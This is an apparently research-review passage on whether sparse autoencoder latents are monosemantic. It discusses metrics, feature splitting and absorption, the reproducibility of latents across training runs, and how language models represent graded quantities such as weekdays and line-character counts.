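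A person looking at the merged latent's strongest examples would probably call it a "storm" latent and judge it monosemantic. Features that often occur together tend to share a theme, so this kind of mixing is hard to detect from a list of inputs. We can detect it here only because we know the true features.

The trade-off with purity arises when an SAE has too few latents, or can use too few at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature SAE had a latent for every feature and an L0 equal to the number of features present, and it recovered all of them.

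*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* also uses the theorem to test existing measures of interpretability. It argues that when one SAE has both more active latents and a larger error than another, a good measure should give it the better score. On one set of Gemma SAEs, a measure based on automatic descriptions ranked 89% of such pairs in the wrong order, and no common measure clearly passed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the theorem is about the purest SAE possible within each limit on active latents and error, whereas the test compares SAEs that were trained to reconstruct activations. And if too many active latents also cause mixing, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, a good measure should sometimes get worse as the number of active latents grows.

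### Do latents beat neurons?

Fereidouni and colleagues compared SAE latents with the units of the models they came from, using five datasets of labelled text. For each unit, they estimated how its activations were distributed on each of $k$ concepts, such as news about sport and news about business. Their separability score is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\left(H(f_1) + \dots + H(f_k)\right)}{\log_2 k}}$$

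where $f_i$ is the distribution for concept $i$, $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. The score is 0 if the unit responds identically to every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. These are the averages for Gemma-2-2B:

| Dataset | Model's own units | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
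| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The latents score higher than the neurons on every dataset, and also in a version of DeepSeek-R1. But the comparison favours the latents, partly because the "neurons" here are coordinates of the model's hidden state, where we should expect polysemanticity, as in BERT. The score is also set to 1 whenever a unit fires for only one concept, which helps latents that rarely fire.

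That rule may explain why, among the SAEs with 16,000 latents, the score for parts of speech fell from 0.54 to 0.43 when L0 rose from 116 to 285. The drop seems to conflict with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found signs of mixing in the same model when L0 was well below 200. The best L0 could differ between layers, but the score may partly reward sparsity itself.

A high score doesn't require a single meaning either. A latent that activates at about 2 on sport and about 8 on business would score close to 1 on those two topics. Fereidouni and colleagues are willing to call this latent monosemantic because its activation shows which topic is present, but it is polysemantic by the usual definition.

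Their attempts to stop the model from recognising one concept while leaving the others intact are better evidence. One method weakens each activation according to how likely it is to come from the target concept. It was more precise on latents than on the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. With 65,000 latents, removing a news topic reduced accuracy by 62 percentage points on that topic and by 2 on the others.

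However, simply switching off the latents most active for a concept was more precise than switching off the model's own most active units in only 19 of 40 comparisons. For parts of speech, switching off latents reduced accuracy on the other classes by as much as on the target. If each latent stood for one concept, switching it off should have removed that concept with little effect on others. Some of the damage may come from switching off many latents at once.

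### One concept, many latents

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, approach the question from the concept's side. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score starts with the latent that best predicts a concept and combines three numbers:

- **Capacity** is the accuracy of that latent alone.
- **Local disentanglement** is twice the drop in accuracy when the researchers remove that latent and use the next best one.
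- **Global disentanglement** is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding more latents.

The score is the capacity multiplied by the average of the local and global values. For example, an SAE for Llama-3-8B had a capacity of 0.75, a local value of 0.10 and a global value of 0.79, which gives a score of about 0.34.

They also trained a "guided" SAE, which receives labelled text and learns to make a chosen latent match each label. Its average score across toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information was 0.52, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of the guided SAE's single latent.

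The scale is misleading because a score of 0.27 is close to what latents with no information about a concept would get. With such latents, accuracy on a balanced test would stay at 0.5 whichever ones were removed or added, so the local value would be 0, the global value 1, and the score 0.25. Both SAEs had 2,048 of their 24,576 latents active at a time, far more than most SAEs do, so the ordinary one may not be typical.

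A low score shows that several latents carry information about one concept, which doesn't mean that any of them has several meanings. "Sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing, but that doesn't make either word ambiguous. Toxicity includes threats, insults and obscenities, so an SAE with a separate monosemantic latent for each would score poorly on "toxicity". Härle and colleagues suggest that dividing toxicity into narrower concepts might raise the score.

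The guided SAE shows that a latent can represent a concept fairly well if someone supplies the labels, but it isn't evidence that an SAE would learn the concept without them.

Other scores have other limitations. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the similarity between images that activate a unit, giving more weight to stronger activations. That could give a "cutlery" latent a low score because forks and spoons look different. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither labelled concepts nor a second model to judge similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, note that there is little agreement on which benchmarks to use.

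### The busiest latents are the least clear

Averages over latents can also hide the fact that a few latents account for a disproportionate share of the activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. Across more than 600 SAEs with thousands of latents each, the ten latents that fired most often contributed a median of 7.8% of the activation.

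To measure how interpretable a latent is, they had a language model rank three new texts by how strongly each would activate the latent, using only an automatically generated description of it. Random guessing would produce a perfect ranking one time in six. The model ranked the texts perfectly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

The difference is small but fairly consistent, appearing in 65% of the SAEs. It was about 5 percentage points for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents, and not significant for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Zhang and Wang also tested 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, and there too the activity of dominant latents was less confined to a single concept. This suggests that dominant latents score lower because they mix concepts, and not just because their meanings are broad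 and hard to put into words.

Dominant latents were also more redundant, with 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates, meaning other latents with almost the same direction. In one of the paper's examples, from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another fires on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Yet their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one made the model more likely to produce "aim" in the test sentences, by similar amounts.

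Zhang and Wang call this sharding. "The" and "whose" both introduce a noun, so the network may have one general variable for such words, which the SAE has divided by context. The latents' effects suggest that the SAE split a single meaning, although someone who looked only at when the latents fire would conclude that it had separated two.

### Would an SAE find latents in anything?

An SAE produces discrete latents whether or not the network has discrete features. Its decoder is a finite list of directions, and the penalty or limit on active latents keeps most latents at zero on any given input. If the activations were spread evenly around a circle, with no natural divisions, a dictionary of eight latents would still contain only eight directions. Finding separate latents that rarely fire is therefore not evidence that the network's variables are separate.

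The experiments on artificial data show that SAEs can find discrete features when those exist and the settings are right. To draw conclusions about a real network, we also need to know that an SAE's results would look worse if the features were not discrete. One reason for doubt is that automatic descriptions can score well on random structure, as mentioned earlier. Another, which Härle and colleagues cite, is that SAEs tend to learn different latents even when they share the same design and are trained on the same data and layer. If there were one set of discrete features and the conditions for recovery held, repeated training should find the same set.

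A useful control would be to train one SAE on real activations and another on artificial activations that have the same average and the same correlations between neurons but are otherwise random. If the real activations are sums of a few discrete features, the first SAE should need far fewer active latents than the second for equally good reconstruction. Comparing latents with neurons can't replace this control, because a flexible dictionary might beat the neurons on either kind of data.

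Even a clear result would show only that the activations have a sparse structure, not that a polysemantic neuron is ambiguous. A network that used a few general variables at a time could produce the same structure.

The interventions of Fereidouni and colleagues are the best evidence that latents correspond to something the network uses, and a good reason to prefer latents to the model's own units for editing. But they can't show that the underlying variables are discrete, because the datasets had already divided the texts into classes. In the toxicity test of Härle and colleagues, for example, the texts came with toxicity ratings between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted everything above 0.5 as toxic. A latent that rose smoothly with toxicity and one that switched on at 0.5 would both have received a perfect score.

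## Does dividing features into finer ones come to an end?

An ambiguous word has a few meanings, and once we have separated them there are no more to find. But we can keep dividing a general word like "aunt" for as long as we can think of subkinds, first by side of the family, then by age, and so on. This suggests a test for units in a network. A few divisions should be enough to separate the meanings of an ambiguous unit, while it should always be possible to divide a general one further.

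The test needs care because each meaning of an ambiguous word is usually general as well. After separating the two meanings of "bat", we can still divide the animals into fruit bats and vampire bats. Only the separation of unrelated things should come to an end. Researchers can test this by training larger and larger SAEs on the same layer and comparing their latents.

### Splitting

In a larger dictionary, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an example from Bricken and colleagues in which a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a split as a case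 where the narrow latents barely overlap and together cover about the same inputs as the broad one.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect the first letter of a token. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the letter L had two latents, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split if an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03.

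"Starts with L" is a general concept with two subkinds, not an ambiguous one. Splitting it does little harm, since a researcher can easily recombine the two latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more awkward case, in which a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. No latent for punctuation in general is left, although that category may be what affects the model's behaviour.

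### Absorption

Sometimes the broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some of the cases it appears to cover. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

The "short" latent's direction had a component along "starts with S" about a fifth as large as the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They call this absorption because the specific latent now adds some of the "starts with S" component that the main latent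 would otherwise add.

Chanin and colleagues showed the cause in a small experiment. They trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. They then changed the data so that one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occurred only together with another, present on 25%. The latent for the more common feature now switched off whenever the rarer feature was present, and the direction of the rarer feature's latent became the sum of both features.

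The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement. Only the general feature is present on 20% of inputs, and both are present on 5%. If each feature has its own latent, the average penalty from these two features is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30.$$

With absorption, one latent of length $\sqrt{2}$ covers the inputs that contain both, and the average penalty is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.27.$$

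The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the SAE with the hole has the lower loss.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35. They caution that these rates are measured against the directions of trained probes, which may not be the units the model uses. *C²R* (2026) tries to reduce both splitting and absorption with a training penalty for spreading one feature over several latents.

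Similarly, people rarely call a square a rectangle, because they have a more specific word, but "rectangle" still covers squares. In the artificial data, the general latent's direction still matched the general feature exactly, but the latent didn't fire on some examples of that feature. Someone who interpreted the Gemma latent from its inputs alone might conclude that it means "starts with S, except for 'short'". That exception comes from the dictionary and is probably not a distinction the model makes.

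### Are larger dictionaries finer or just more complete?

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error grows, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so they have to replace its corresponding latents with the new one instead of just adding it. Testing every combination would take too long, so in practice they classify a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

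By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and the smallest SAE has nothing similar. So larger dictionaries add new features as well as dividing existing ones, and their continued improvement is not in itself evidence of endless division. The squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. The first doubling reduced it by 0.50 and the last by only 0.07, but every increase in size reduced it.

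Their second method tests whether latents are atomic by training a new SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of another SAE's latents instead of on a model's activations. Leask and colleagues used 2,304 meta-latents to describe 49,152 latents, with about four active for each. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

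This is good evidence that latents share parts in a way people can understand, but weaker evidence that they consist of those parts. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Apart from the capital E, little on the list distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists, so what distinguishes him may lie in the unexplained 45%. The language model's test was also fairly easy, since the four wrong answers were random latents and a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to pick the right one.

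A latent can also be monosemantic without being atomic, because having parts is different from having several meanings. "Bachelor" in the sense of an unmarried man combines "unmarried" and "man", but this doesn't make it ambiguous. Similarly, the Einstein latent stands for something that is German *and* a scientist *and* famous, whereas neuron 4e:55 fires on a cat *or* a car.

### Nine latents for six features

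Leask and colleagues use an example from Lewis Smith to explain why larger SAEs combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) separately from three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A small SAE might learn these six features, while a larger one might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

The nine latents contain no new information, but they are sparser. A blue square activates two latents in the small dictionary but only one in the large dictionary, which lowers the sparsity penalty, as absorption does. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Three properties with ten values each would give 30 features but 1,000 combinations.

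An SAE with one latent for every training input could reconstruct each input perfectly with a single active latent, but it would explain nothing. Nothing in the loss, therefore, stops the division at the features the network uses. A large enough SAE would keep dividing an ambiguous unit long after separating the unit's meanings, so the simple version of the test fails, because continued splitting doesn't show that the original unit was general.

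### Two senses of "too" and three uses of "let"

Since the ordinary loss does not stop at atomic latents, *MetaSAEs* adds a term that is meant to favour them. It trains an SAE and a meta-SAE at the same time. If the meta-SAE's reconstruction of a latent's direction $d_i$ is $\hat{d}_i$, the latent's penalty is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a constant. The penalty is 1 if the meta-SAE can rebuild the direction perfectly from shared parts, and close to 0 if it can't. Training therefore pushes the latents towards directions that are hard to build from a small common stock.

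On GPT-2 large, the method reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised an interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248. The score measures how well a language model can use a description of a latent to distinguish real examples from altered ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the SAE was slightly less accurate. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions increased the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE.

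The best illustrations are two words for which the ordinary SAE had one latent and the new one had several:

| Latent | Score |
|---|---|
| "too", all uses (ordinary SAE) | 0.727 |
| "too" as in "too hot" | 0.681 |
| "too" as in "me too" | 0.174 |
| "let", all uses (ordinary SAE) | 0.641 |
| "let" as in "Let's go" | 0.646 |
| "let" as in allowing something | 0.497 |
| "let" as in "Let me now turn to" | 0.273 |

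The two senses of "too" are clearly different, so it makes sense for an SAE to separate them. But four of the five new latents scored lower than the latent they replaced, and the fifth scored barely higher. The merged latents for "too" and "let" scored about three times the average, probably because each had a simple meaning, the word itself. This conflicts with the paper's argument that blended latents should score badly because no single description fits them.

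The separation of "too" is also incomplete, because the two new latents must fire together on some tokens. Their firing correlates with the old latent's at 0.71 and 0.80. The squares of these correlations add up to 1.14, but they could add up to at most about 1 if the new latents never fired together. For "let", the squares add up to 0.90, which is compatible with a clean separation.

The penalty doesn't refer to meaning or mark a point where division should stop. Both SAEs had 20,480 latents, so the extra latents for "too" and "let" replaced something elsewhere in the dictionary. A stronger penalty did not make the latents more atomic. At the highest setting, the correlations between latents rose above those of the ordinary SAE.

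### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, try to define the floor mathematically. They call a set of directions atoms if sums of a few of them reproduce the network's activations and no two such sums are the same. Donoho and Elad's condition guarantees the second requirement. If at most $K$ atoms are active at once, it limits the largest overlap $\mu$ to

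$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K - 1}.$$

A single bad pair would disqualify a whole dictionary, so Hu and colleagues exclude the most extreme overlaps and the inputs that activate the most atoms, then record how little they must exclude for the condition to hold. They call the result stability, but it measures how distinguishable the latents in one dictionary are, not whether another training run would find them again.

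They compared five types of SAE in each of eight combinations of model and dataset. The correlation between stability and human judgements of monosemanticity was 0.71. Their own type, which lets latents take negative as well as positive values above a threshold, had a stability above 98% in all eight combinations, while some TopK SAEs scored about 40%.

Types of SAE with more distinguishable latents also tend to have more monosemantic ones. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.93. This is encouraging, but each of the 40 points is an average over many latents, so the relationship may not hold between individual latents in one dictionary.

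More importantly, a dictionary of six features and a dictionary of nine combinations both meet the condition. With separate latents for colours and shapes, two are active at a time, so the overlap has to be below 1/3. It is zero, because the directions are perpendicular. With nine latents for combinations, only one is active at a time, so the overlap has to be below 1, and the largest is 1/2. The theorem guarantees that an activation has only one description in a given dictionary, but this may be true of several dictionaries.

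Hu and colleagues also compared their atoms with sememes, which are supposed to be the smallest units of human meaning, using HowNet, a database in which experts have described words in terms of sememes. Only about 1% of sememes matched a single atom, and most needed more than six. Combining atoms helped mainly by covering more of the words that belong to a sememe. This suggests that each atom covers a subkind, as a feature for commas covers one kind of punctuation. The atoms may be finer than human concepts, but splitting a general concept into pieces would produce the same pattern, and a larger dictionary might divide those pieces again.

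### Would another run find the same latents?

If latents are the network's own units, repeated training should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) twice trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents had a close match in the second run. The overlap was greater for smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing activation space into categories, which can be divided further.

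Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more detailed picture. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared, meaning that another run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They then compared different types of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% of runs |
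|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 50% | 12% |

The network is the same in every row, so these differences come from the method. The ReLU SAE was the most consistent but reconstructed activations less accurately. Changing the settings can make a much larger difference. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of several settings on a small Pythia model. With 64 active latents, 64% of the latents reappeared in both other runs. With 256, only 3% did, partly because most latents hardly ever fired.

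A better training method can also raise consistency without any change to the network. *Aligned Training* (2026) does so by tying each latent's encoder weights more closely to its direction. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, want researchers to make consistency a goal. That would make results easier to compare between laboratories, but the more researchers select methods for consistency, the less they can infer about the network from consistent results.

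Still, the method alone can't explain the consistency. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, a far smaller share of latents reappeared, so consistency can reveal a problem that automatic descriptions miss. In the trained network, removing latents that reappeared harmed the model's predictions much more than removing latents that didn't. Lim and colleagues found that matched latents mostly fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the similarity of their directions isn't just a coincidence.

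A latent that reappears across runs therefore probably reflects some regularity in the network's activations, but it isn't necessarily one of the network's units. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting weights, so every run should learn a latent for "starts with S" that fails to fire on much the same words. Nine latents for coloured shapes could reappear just as consistently.

A latent that fails to reappear in another training run isn't necessarily an artefact. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though those features were real by construction. Different runs found the plane but divided it differently. In GPT-2, too, the latents that didn't reappear came from a region of activation space that was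 similar from run to run.

### How fine a division does an explanation need?

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. Zhang and Wang similarly define an atomic unit as one that a given explanation does not divide further. On their account, a latent is monosemantic only relative to a list of concepts at a stated level of detail. If a layer had one correct number of concepts, a dictionary with more latents than that would have to contain duplicates or latents that never fire. But nobody can tell whether a narrower latent is a duplicate without first deciding how narrow the concepts should be.

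This seems right, and Ayonrinde and Millière likewise accept that what counts as a single meaning depends on the grain we choose. But once we have chosen what to explain, whether a division is too fine is a matter of fact. Suppose we want to know why Gemma answers "L" when someone asks for the first letter of a word. If the latents for lowercase and uppercase L have the same effect on that answer, separating them adds nothing to the explanation. Separating them probably does matter if we want to explain how the model copies a name with its capital letter.

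Two latents can be the same in one respect and different in another, so checking whether they are the same feature takes care. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular directions. A third way to compare latents is by how removing each one changes the output. But if the later layers are linear, this similarity can never exceed the similarity of the latents' firing. Two halves of a split latent never fire together, so they would score zero even if they did the same thing.

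A fairer comparison adds each latent's direction to the same inputs, as Zhang and Wang did for the latents that fire on "the" and "whose". This comparison also improves the original test. InceptionV1 has to tell a tabby from a Persian cat, so even after we had separated cats from cars in 4e:55, dividing the cats by breed could still help explain the network's answers. But the network should treat the breeds alike for some purposes, such as telling a cat from a dog. If 4e:55 is ambiguous, we should find no purpose for which the network treats cats and cars alike.

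## What happens to concepts that vary by degree?

A dictionary of latents is a list of separate items, but some of what a network represents varies by degree. Splitting cats into tabbies and Persians at least follows divisions that exist among cats. Temperature has no such divisions, so if an SAE has one latent for 10 to 15 degrees and another for 15 to 20, the boundary at 15 comes from the SAE.

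A single graded activation can be hard to interpret. Suppose a latent for hot weather reaches half its usual maximum while a model reads a weather report. The activation might track a quantity, so that half the maximum stands for about 20°C. It might track confidence that the temperature is above 30°C, if the report's only clue is a mention of sunscreen. Or it might reflect a borderline case of "hot", if the report gives the temperature as exactly 26°C. Only the third case is vagueness. The first involves no category, and the second involves a category with a sharp boundary but too little information to tell whether the temperature falls inside it.

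An experimenter can try to tell whether an activation represents temperature or confidence by changing one thing at a time. Raising the stated temperature should steadily change an activation that represents temperature, across the whole scale. Making the report less reliable should lower confidence without changing the estimated temperature. If the activation stays in the middle even when the model has the exact temperature, missing information about the weather can't be the reason.

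Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the size of a concept score has no meaning by itself, because the scale is arbitrary. By the same reasoning, an activation of 0.5 doesn't mean "half hot". In their account, a score's meaning depends on which changes to an object raise it. For example, a score may stand for size if enlarging an apple raises it.

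### What does a weak activation mean?

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a latent's strong activations fit its label better than its weak ones. A year later, Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well pieces of text matched a latent's description, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker. They suggested that activation strength might encode confidence, or that a latent might fire most strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas. Their Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, seemed to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They also suggested that the SAE might just be imperfect.

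Typicality is easy to confuse with vagueness. A penguin is a less typical bird than a robin, but it is definitely a bird. If a latent fires weakly on penguins, its activation could reflect how typical an example is, even if the category has a sharp boundary.

Weak activations matter because they are so common. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, estimates by eye that fewer than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's activations are strong enough to fit its label. A commenter replied that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones does. That suggests weak activations are not pure noise, and that counting every activation equally understates how well the label fits.

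There is another possible reason for a weak activation, which comes from geometry. Suppose a network represents a quantity by the angle of a point around a circle, and its confidence by the point's distance from the centre. A latent whose direction has length 1 then has an activation of

$$r \cos\theta,$$

where $r$ is the distance and $\theta$ is the angle between the point and the latent's direction. (This ignores any threshold.) An activation of 0.71 could come from a point at distance 1 that lies 45° away, or from a point at distance 0.71 in exactly the latent's direction. In the first case the network is sure of a neighbouring value, and in the second it is less sure of this one. The latent alone can't distinguish them, but a second latent at 45° can, because its activation is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

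### How warm is 70 degrees?

In the 1970s, William Labov studied vague categories by asking people to name drawings of cups, mugs and bowls. People agreed on the names of typical shapes but disagreed about intermediate ones, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl but too wide for a cup. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that individuals also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same questions again a few weeks later.

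Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, looked for similar gradation in RoBERTa, a language model trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it sentences like "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and recorded the probability it assigned to "It is warm in the living room" following from that. They did this for five temperature words, with 13,410 pairs of sentences in all. Two of their examples, which state no unit, gave these scores:

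| Stated temperature | freezing | cold | cool | warm | hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 70 degrees | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The scores for "hot" were roughly the square of the scores for "warm". Lotfi Zadeh, who developed fuzzy set theory, had proposed squaring to represent the word "very", so that someone who is tall to degree 0.9 is very tall to degree 0.81. On that reading, the model treats "hot" as "very warm". The pattern didn't hold for the cold words, though, and the model was unreliable in Celsius, scoring "cold" higher than "hot" at 50°C.

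These scores are probabilities, so they measure confidence. But when the first sentence gives the temperature and its unit, a middling score can't come from doubt about the weather. The remaining doubt is about the word, which is much closer to vagueness. Even so, as with "tall", the gradual scores could come from many people's different sharp cut-offs. Misra and Rayz also fitted smooth curves through noisy results, which could hide a jump. A closer equivalent of McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment would put the same question to one model in many wordings, and check whether the scores for each wording jump at its own cut-off or rise gradually.

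### Days of the week in a circle

Those experiments examined only a model's output. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied how networks represent graded concepts internally. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle, in calendar order, in the activations rebuilt from one group. Other groups gave the same arrangement for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

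A two-dimensional pattern might just be two ordinary features combined. The paper therefore calls a feature reducible if shifting and rotating the axes can split it into two parts that are independent, like latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, so the parts aren't independent, and because both parts are usually present. Real activations never meet this definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of latents on how close each came to being irreducible. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

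They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 questions about days correctly and 143 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything else to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right and 10 of the 144 about months, so having a circle doesn't necessarily mean a model can calculate with it.

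### A ring or seven spokes?

If the days lie on a circle, a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" shifted the representation towards Tuesday and "very early" shifted it towards Sunday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Their first experiment moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. A step hardly affected the later layers when the activation was near one of the days, but had a large effect when it was between days.

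The same movement near the output produced a smooth change, which other researchers had taken as evidence of a continuous ring. But activations so close to the output translate almost directly into word probabilities, so probability can shift smoothly from "Monday" to "Tuesday" even if the model represents no time between them.

Next they looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. Stating a clock time shifted a day's representation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two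 hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

Uncertainty between days didn't fill the gaps either. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the two days became more evenly balanced. At an even split it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt left no doubt about the day. This wording describes how often the flight leaves on each day, which is not quite the same as doubt about one flight. However, prompts that gave odds or percentages showed the same pattern.

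The model represents a quantity separately from its confidence in it. The hour has its own direction, the spoke nearest the activation gives the day, and the activation's distance from the centre reflects confidence. None of this is vagueness, because one day changes to the next exactly at midnight.

This is strong evidence about weekdays but weaker evidence about curved features in general. There are only seven days, and each has its own token, so we should expect a network to keep them separate. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work, and note that researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others.

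### Counting characters along a curve

A better example of a real quantity comes from text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, a model has to track how many characters are already on the line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found ten latents that track this count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Each latent's activation rises and falls smoothly as the count increases, and about two latents are active at a time.

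The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in only six dimensions. The position along the curve gives the count, and the distance from the origin gives the model's confidence in it. When they swapped in the average for a different count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed.

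A curve has two advantages over a straight line. On a straight line, 150 counts could only be far enough apart if some activations were enormous. The model also has to detect when the count is approaching the width of the line of text. If the count and the width each lay along a single direction, comparing them would amount to multiplying them, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the text line. With curves, the model can rotate one against the other so that a count of 45, for example, lines up with a width of 50, which makes the match strongest shortly before the text line ends.

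A character count is exact, and the overlap between latents doesn't make it vague. Classifiers trained to read the count from an early layer were typically off by about 5 characters, so the model seems to have an imprecise estimate of it.

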